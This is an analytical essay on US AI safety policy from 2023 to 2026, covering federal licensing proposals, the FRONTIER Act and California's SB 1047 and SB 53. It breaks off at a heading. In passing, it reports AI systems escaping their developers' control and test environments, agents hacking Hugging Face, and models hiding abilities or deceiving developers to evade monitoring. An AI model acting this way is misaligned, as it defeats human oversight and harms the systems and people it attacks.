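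This makes CAISSI a useful comparison for the 2025 renaming, when Lutnick removed one word from one office's name while NIST kept using "AI" everywhere else. The 2025 change does need an explanation connected with the word removed. Counting both changes as steps in a retreat from safety would mean treating one president's taste in vocabulary as evidence about his policy on risk.

The small decision to reorder the words and add "Advancing" does seem to have been made locally, perhaps to keep an abbreviation that sounded like the old one. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have given the Center for SI Standards and Innovation.

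The word Trump chose, "superintelligence", also does not suit his purpose especially well, because researchers use it for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every subject, the kind many of them most fear losing control of. NIST announced that the centre's recent work includes draft guidance on "SI-driven uplift", meaning the extra help that a model gives someone with a task, and practices for handling incidents while developers train and test models. The centre was therefore still publishing guidance on misuse and accidents, and the Associated Press's statement that it had stopped publishing its research is true mainly of its evaluations of particular models.

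### The change of tone in autumn 2026

Trump began to speak differently about AI risk at about the time he renamed the technology. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that the force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was to coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and public groups. Trump also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. In early December he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that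 "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Before he changed his tone, his administration had already signed new testing agreements in May and, in June, ordered classified benchmarks and interfered directly with the release of two companies' models. Within a year of Lutnick's 2025 statement, the government was again acting on the dangers of advanced AI. The models' growing ability to hack and several alarming accidents probably did more to bring about this change than any argument about terminology.

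But the government's renewed interest did not restore the old institute's role. A few senior officials now made the important decisions, often in private, and the White House had not explained how it would check whether companies kept to the pact. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

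Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer in July that a frightening incident might create sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". Reports of out-of-control agents multiplied over the following months, but in November the centre still had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

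## Federal licensing proposals from 2023 to 2026

A licensing body would have had the power to stop the release of a model, which neither the US institute nor its renamed successors ever had. In 2023, two senators, a number of safety advocates and the head of OpenAI supported creating such a body, but no licensing bill reached a floor vote in either chamber.

### How a licence would work

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compare licensing for AI with the permission that governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The law would first set a threshold, so that most developers never had to apply. Many proposals measure it in computing power, often 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

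operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10^25 operations and falls just below the line. Another two trillion tokens would take it over. A developer can work this out before training starts, which is the attraction of the measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger because better data and methods can make a smaller model just as capable.

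A developer above the threshold would apply to a regulator and submit test results or the model itself. Testing would cover dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The regulator would grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. After release, the developer would have to keep reporting, and the regulator could withdraw the licence if the developer broke the rules or the model proved more dangerous than expected.

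The licence could cover deployment, development or both. Most existing schemes work like a deployment licence. For example, a company may not sell a drug until it has passed its trials. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough for AI, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use unreleased models internally. They found precedents for licensing development in special certificates for experimental aircraft and federal controls on people who handle dangerous pathogens.

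Some weaker rules are easy to mistake for licensing. The simplest test is what happens if the government does nothing. A developer who needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a government veto can go ahead unless an official objects. Registration is weaker still, since the developer only files information and the government has no grounds to refuse the filing.

### From Altman's testimony to the Romney bill

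At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Industry was already divided on this, and at the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the models.

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared two months later and was more cautious about licensing than Altman. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper mainly proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement. It treated licensing as one enforcement option, for only the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate. It warned that requiring licenses for existing models could burden developers out of proportion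 to the risk. The paper also cited public support for regulation. In a poll from January 2022, 52% supported requiring a regulator's approval before the release of certain AI systems, and in an April survey 70% did.

That September, the chair of the subcommittee where Altman had testified, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its first heading called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, but readers differed on what companies would have to do. The law firm Akin Gump wrote in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) that they would have to register. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that campaigned for strict rules, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that they would have to apply for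 a licence and receive one. The second reading is probably right, because Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* says the new body could audit companies seeking licences, and there would be little point in those audits if it could not turn applicants down. The senators did not specify grounds for refusing a licence. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but the two senators did not turn the framework into a licensing bill.

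Two proposals in April 2024 were more explicit. Mitt Romney, a Republican, and three Senate colleagues from both sides of the aisle outlined a plan to require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. The Center for AI Policy published model legislation that would require permits for the most worrying systems and offer a quick exemption for narrow, plainly harmless tools.

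The bill that Romney's group introduced, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, replaced the licence with a power to prohibit a model's release. A developer would have to test its model with a government-designed evaluation, submit the results and notify a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the developer had done too little about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Knowingly defying a prohibition carried up to ten years in prison. The office did not have to review every model, and a model it did not review needed no approval. The bill did not state whether a developer had to hold back its model during a review, and left timelines to later regulations. Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024, two weeks before he retired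 and the Congress ended, so it had no chance of passing.

Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025 with a bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit to the tests, some of them classified, but would not have to pass them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fines for noncompliance at $1 million a day or more.

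| Proposal | Date | Approval needed before release? | Government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony | May 2023 | Yes | Refuse or withdraw a licence |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | July 2023 | Possibly, for the highest-risk models | Options from certification to licensing |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Probably | License companies and audit applicants |
| Romney group's outline | April 2024 | Yes | Decide how widely a developer may share a model |
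| Center for AI Policy's model bill | April 2024 | Yes, for the most worrying systems | Refuse a permit |
| Romney group's bill | December 2024 | No | Review a model and prohibit its release |
| Hawley's bill | September 2025 | No, but testing is compulsory | Test models and fine developers |

### Who objected, and why

The most common objection was that large firms would capture the regulator. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made it in a June 2023 essay, less than a month after Altman's testimony. He warned of a government-protected cartel that would shut out start-ups and open-source developers. His firm's investments gave him a stake in the outcome.

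Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, reached a similar conclusion that month, though they did not share that interest. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*, they argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. They also argued that it would not work, because as the cost of training a given model falls, more people can afford it, including those who would never apply for a licence. They thought society would do better to strengthen its defences against misuse, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, than to try to keep capable models out of the wrong hands.

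Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of the point about capture, writing that regulators who know less than the industry are easy to capture and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulators are competent. Their remedies included subsidies for small developers, a waiting period before officials take jobs in industry, and public investment in expertise. These would help, but it is still awkward that the leading company had asked for the system. Altman's testimony looks like an exception to the 2025 private governance paper's claim that technology companies seldom lobby for rules that exclude competitors, although he also told the senators that he did not want to burden small companies.

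Open models were harder to license because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, anyone can copy and modify them, and withdrawing the licence does not retrieve the copies. Supporters of licensing therefore want models checked before release, while opponents expect that a cautious regulator would refuse open release altogether. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher whom *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks for his feedback, argued in July 2023 that controls on developing models would put a general-purpose technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, which he considered more dangerous than wide access. Meta and IBM, which both release open models, also had commercial reasons to defend them, and in December 2023 they launched an alliance to promote open AI.

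Much of this dispute depends on marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a rival's product. Kapoor, Narayanan and others argued in early 2024 that research had not yet shown a large marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence then, but it has become harder to defend for cyber-attacks now that models can find and exploit software flaws. The spread of capable Chinese open models, however, supports the other half of the two critics' argument, because the US government cannot easily license a developer in China. Romney's bill covered any large model accessible to users in the United States, a rule that would have been difficult to enforce against a file that people can download from abroad.

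Supporters of regulation worried about the lack of agreed tests as much as opponents did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that lawmakers would first have to define the key elements of a licensing scheme. Its director had told Congress that a new agency might be needed to license AI software. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that developers and governments lacked robust evaluations, and feared that premature rules might entrench poor methods or delay safety research. For people worried about catastrophe, a licence based on a bad test could be worse than no licence, because it would give false reassurance. Romney's bill allowed a year to design the evaluation and limited it to five kinds of risk. It left out loss of control, where a model can defeat the test by hiding its abilities.

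Some advocates continued to support licensing despite these doubts. In September 2023 Daniel Colson, who directed an AI policy institute, named licensing for training and deployment as one of safety advocates' three most important objectives. The Fashion Law quotes his statement in *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. Accepting a disclosure law would be a real concession for advocates like him, but a much smaller one for Anderljung and colleagues, who had put reporting among their main proposals and kept licensing in reserve.

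### Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal for disclosure

Some people also supported disclosure on its merits rather than as a fallback. In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published an article in *Time* on transparency in frontier AI development. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI that year because he doubted that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, which he expected soon. Ball was much more sceptical of regulation and had opposed California's SB 1047, while Kokotajlo had criticized OpenAI for opposing it.

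They agreed on four measures. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, even if it had not released the model. It would publish the goals and principles it trained its models to follow. It would publish its safety case and the risks it foresaw. Employees who reported dangerous practices would have legal protection. The first measure would cover models that companies use only internally, which an ordinary deployment licence would not cover.

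The article came out about two weeks after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so Kokotajlo may have backed disclosure partly because nothing stronger could pass. Ball's support is better evidence that disclosure had other grounds, because his side had just won and he had no need to offer anything. Both could also argue, regardless of the veto, that people who disagree about how dangerous a technology is can still agree to find out more about it. Organized opposition is therefore not needed to explain why anyone would propose transparency laws, though it may help explain why lawmakers went no further.

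### Did licensing fade before the campaigns of 2024?

Licensing had lost momentum before the opposition was well organized. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers to report their test results but not to seek permission. This is only weak evidence that he had rejected licensing, because creating a licensing agency would have required Congress. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework missed its end-of-year target at about the same time. The 2024 campaigns mainly targeted SB 1047, which was not a licensing bill. Its sponsor introduced it in February, before most of the lobbying against it began.

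The opponents had made their arguments by then. Andreessen's essay was six months old when his partner Ben Horowitz announced in December 2023 that their firm would, for the first time, support political candidates according to their views on technology. But in 2023 the opponents were mostly publishing essays and giving evidence, as were independent critics. If those arguments weakened licensing, it is impossible to tell whether the opponents or the independent critics were responsible.

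Romney's group is the exception. It proposed a licence in April 2024 and introduced a bill with a veto in December, and the campaign against SB 1047 ran in the months between. The bill kept the power to prohibit a release but dropped the general duty to obtain permission, which is consistent with a concession to opponents. It also says new requirements should not bar new entrants, which answers the complaint that licensing protects incumbents. But Andreessen, Narayanan and Anderljung had all made versions of that complaint, so the clause doesn't show which critic the senators had in mind. They may equally have wanted to spare a new office from reviewing every model, or to win over a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan. No published draft or testimony establishes their reason.

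Altman reversed his position in May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". By then the government agreed with him, and competition with China dominated the hearing. Licensing lost its best-known supporter in industry, but his reversal came two years too late to explain why Congress had not acted on licensing.

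Licensing most likely failed to win a majority in 2023 because the idea was demanding and had no agreed tests, and because Congress passed little AI legislation of any kind. Organized opposition likely made it harder to revive later. In June 2026 licensing was still sensitive enough for President Trump to disclaim it in his order on advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after that order, Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader AI law that would ban certain state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

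The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it, including risk assessments, by the time it is released. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, as the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by an independent verification organization, with a report at least every six months.

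The bill would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Its closest equivalent is registration, because a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a complete one. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company with $1 billion to spend on AI.

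The bill would license verification organizations rather than AI developers. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. This partly addresses the lack of agreed tests, because each organization would propose its own and the government would judge them, so Congress would not have to choose. But the standard is loose. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could disagree widely about both.

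The strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would be similar to withdrawing a licence, except that developers would not have needed one. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the secretary makes a fresh finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. In return, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That limit would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a stronger case against the improvised restrictions of June 2026, at least where officials justified them by citing such a risk.

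Romney's bill would have created an under secretary for AI safety, and the FRONTIER Act would create one for AI security. The later bill covers more, although the new title suggests a narrower subject. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and developers would have to report models that deceive them to escape monitoring. Romney's safety office could not have required tests for either behavior. The FRONTIER Act is weaker in some other ways. For example, officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

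The bill would also prevent states from filling the gaps. They could not impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, or require outside certification or approval before release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The ban in the June draft would have lasted three years, but the ban in the bill has no end date. Companies that dislike differing state rules therefore have a reason to support the bill, and advocates have to decide whether national audits and emergency powers are worth the loss of these state powers.

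The sponsors presented the bill partly as a response to recent incidents. Republican Erin Houchin mentioned an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor who called the bill imperfect, later sought to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A separate House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

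By then, senators were discussing something closer to release approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described talks on a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would override state AI laws. Like Romney's proposal, it would give the government a veto, unless the final text made developers wait for an answer before release. Ted Cruz, one of the three negotiators, had in 2024 blocked a bill to make even the voluntary US institute permanent. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

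## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

While Congress was still debating, California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Neither bill required developers to get permission before releasing a model, so the change from one to the other was not a retreat from licensing. SB 1047 would have made developers take specified precautions and let the state sue careless ones, whereas SB 53 mostly makes developers disclose the precautions they take.

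### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

A developer's main duty was to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in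 the same position. To judge it, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol that included tests for these risks, and be able to shut the model down promptly. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The objection about open models was weak because the requirement covered only the training run and the copies that the developer controlled, not weights that other people had downloaded.

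Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to test it and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the part of the bill most like licensing, but the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

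The attorney general could have sought a court order, damages and a civil penalty. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped its audit without endangering anyone would have risked a court order but not this fine.

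### The campaign and the August amendments

By the time of the veto, 165 companies and organizations had registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported a year later that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, another investor in start-ups, had argued that liability would stifle small companies. OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Some academics did too, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed it along with eight other California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna, who later defended the federal testing centre.

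The complaint about small companies had some basis, although the cost threshold exempted almost all of them. Many start-ups build on open models from large developers, and a developer that feared lawsuits might stop releasing its models. Other claims were misleading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* quotes one claim that a new state office could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". An early version of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and some critics concluded that an honest mistake could send a developer to prison, but perjury requires a knowingly false statement.

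Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the groups that sponsored it, described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury and the fines for violations that caused no harm or imminent threat. He also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received developers' safety protocols and audit reports, issued guidance and adjusted the thresholds. Its main tasks went to an existing agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. He replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against harm with a duty of reasonable care, which Brookings thought less rigorous but easier for courts to apply. He also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, to protect people who adapt open models.

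Some amendments strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier text required them to send only to the state. But most of the amendments count as accommodation, because they gave opponents something they had asked for and Wiener would presumably have kept his original clauses without the pressure.

The amendments won cautious support from Anthropic, which had objected to the new division's prescriptive guidance and to penalties before any harm had occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce remained opposed. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, which left the decision to Newsom.

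### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's stated reasons differed from those of most opponents. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so strict standards could apply to a large model's most basic functions. He also wanted any law to rest on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing.

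Newsom did not object to liability, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also rejected the argument that California should leave national security risks to the federal government. But he shared the opponents' concern about innovation, and mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom seemed to think the bill went both too far and not far enough. He said he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office while he could still change the text.

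The law that Newsom signed a year later casts doubt on his first reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it focuses even more on the largest companies. It still exempts the small, specialized models that worried him in 2024. If those models had been his main concern, he would be unlikely to have signed it, so the strictness of SB 1047 probably mattered more to him than which models it covered. He could still have objected to the threshold in SB 1047 and accepted it in SB 53, a disclosure law, because a badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties are light.

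It is less clear how much the campaign influenced Newsom. Transformer wrote that he "buckled under industry pressure", and quoted the founder of Common Sense Media, a group that supported SB 53, as saying that Newsom needed money from the technology industry. Both are opinions from people who wanted regulation, given without evidence of a conversation or document that changed his mind. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto (CalChamber, 2024), but that doesn't show that it persuaded him. Still, the campaign very likely made a veto easier because it included well-known Democrats. Without them, he would have been rejecting a Democratic bill mainly on behalf of investors and companies.

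### The expert report and the growth of SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Li, who had lobbied against the bill, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) compared appointing the group to the tobacco industry's "deny and delay playbook". The comparison is only partly fair, because the veto and the report delayed legislation by a year, but the experts did not deny that it was needed.

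In the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (June 2025) recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They argued that tobacco and energy companies had kept evidence of harm to themselves, and that AI developers likewise know the most about their own models. They thought disclosure alone was not enough, because developers may not understand every risk, and called independent assessment "essential". On thresholds, they suggested using computing power as an easy first filter, if at all, and letting officials change the measure as the technology changed.

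Much of this resembled SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) remarked on how closely the group's draft, published in March, followed the principles of the vetoed bill. The main omission was liability, although *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), sent to the group in April, had covered liability and insurance. The final report mentioned liability mainly as something companies might reduce by showing that they followed good practice.

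Wiener had dropped liability before the group published anything. When he introduced SB 53 in early 2025, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The group's final report led him to add duties in July to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He announced on social media that the new version contained "No liability", and his office repeated the point in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* in September.

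The bill was strongest in mid-July, after Wiener agreed to further amendments in an Assembly committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out these amendments. They included independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small auditing industry time to grow, and a lower threshold for a catastrophe, reduced from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

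### What Wiener gave up in the last weeks

SB 53 lost the audits and several other provisions between late August and 5 September 2025. The table compares the July version, including the committee's amendments, with SB 1047 and the final law. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the final law as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
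|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | Not mentioned |
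| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risks from internal use | Assessed before use, as before release | Assessments published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same as July |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable if someone is killed or injured |
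| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Who updates the thresholds | A state agency, with the board's approval | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Some of the vocabulary changed too. SB 1047 was the "Safe and Secure Innovation" act, while SB 53 is the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". The late amendments also renamed developers' "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks". The law's substance changed in the same direction as its wording, but its definition of catastrophic risk still explicitly includes a model that evades its developer's control.

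This accommodation is unusually well documented. In its September analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of audits, the lower fine, the higher revenue threshold and the other cuts as changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee's staff presumably knew about the negotiations but did not link each cut to a particular opponent.

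Wiener's communications director gave a broader account, telling the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had talked to TechNet, the trade group. When the newspaper asked who had requested individual edits, his staff said they could not answer, and Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, testified that the last amendments followed negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to a CalMatters transcript.

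At least one late change strengthened the bill. The July version required a large developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The final law also requires the developer to "comply with" the protocol, and the developer can be fined for failing to do so.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta responded

Anthropic gave Wiener's office technical help before endorsing SB 53 in September. It also influenced the text less directly. The committee noted in July that Anthropic had recently mentioned the $100 million revenue threshold in its own proposal.

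On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant with the bill if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with the federal testing centre, so the proposal might have exempted it from the start. Lehane presented the proposal as a way to make different rules consistent, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

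The final law gives OpenAI a small part of what Lehane wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. The committee's July analysis describes no such clause, so Wiener probably added it after Lehane's letter. The clause links a concession to a demand more closely than the general growth of lobbying does. But other companies also disliked having to follow different rules in different states, so OpenAI may not have been the only reason for the clause.

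Meta's response was the most mixed, because it could tolerate SB 53 while trying to prevent stricter laws. A spokesman said the company favoured regulation that balanced safeguards with innovation and called SB 53 "a step in that direction", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. At about the same time, Meta launched a California political action committee to resist AI regulation.

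Trade groups objected to paperwork and the loss of trade secrets, but Transformer reported that they did so mostly in Wiener's office, not in public. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) named only eight opponents on 9 September, compared with the 165 that had registered against SB 1047. The counts may not be strictly comparable, and the shorter list omitted the Chamber of Progress, which also opposed the bill. Still, the difference is large, and the September cuts cannot explain most of it, because the opposition was already small in July. Giving up liability probably reduced opposition far more than giving up audits did.

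### The opponents, the governor and the experts

Wiener may have yielded to the organized opposition, to Newsom or to the expert report. The report's influence is the easiest to assess. It cannot explain why he first dropped liability and audits, since his bill of early 2025 already lacked both and the experts published their draft only in March. The experts said little about liability, which may have confirmed his decision to leave it out. But they supported independent assessment, and Wiener still removed the audits. They also wanted officials to be able to update the thresholds easily, but the final law leaves updates to the legislature. The report therefore explains the provisions of SB 53 much better than its omissions.

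Newsom is a more likely cause. In both years, his signature was harder to get than the legislature's votes. The legislature had passed SB 1047 despite the campaign, and in July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee approved SB 53, with the audits still in it, by 10 votes to none. In 2024 Wiener made concessions to companies but, by his own account, got little help from the governor's office, and Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 the governor's staff joined the negotiations, and Newsom signed. In the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

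The opponents' influence on SB 53 is hard to separate from Newsom's, because they had helped bring about the SB 1047 veto that made his approval so important. If he vetoed SB 1047 mainly on their advice, they weakened SB 53 by blocking the earlier bill, whether or not they lobbied much in 2025. They were less responsible if he would have vetoed SB 1047 anyway. There is not enough public evidence to tell which is true.

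Dropping liability and audits addressed none of the criticisms in Newsom's veto message. He had publicly asked for severe and enforceable consequences, and his own experts had recommended independent assessment. Investors had attacked liability, and the committee attributed the removal of audits to the opposition. The opponents seem to have demanded these two changes, and Newsom's veto seems to have created the pressure to accept them. Newsom could have made the same demands in private, but if he did, the participants have not said so.

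Other causes also helped narrow SB 53. Bills often shrink at the end of a session, and this one went through the Assembly's budget committee along with 260 others. The state's Department of Justice had warned that its new duties would cost about $2 million a year, which it could not absorb. This may be why the job of receiving incident reports passed from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services. The expense does not explain the loss of the audits well, since developers would have paid for them. Disclosure also had support on its merits, including from Ball and Kokotajlo in 2024, and Ball later called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices".

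On balance, SB 53 was an accommodation under the threat of a second veto. Wiener chose to drop the liability provisions to get a bill passed, then gave up the audits when the bill was close to passing. Nobody could order him to make these changes, whereas the change at the US institute was imposed.

### The case that the law lost the essential part

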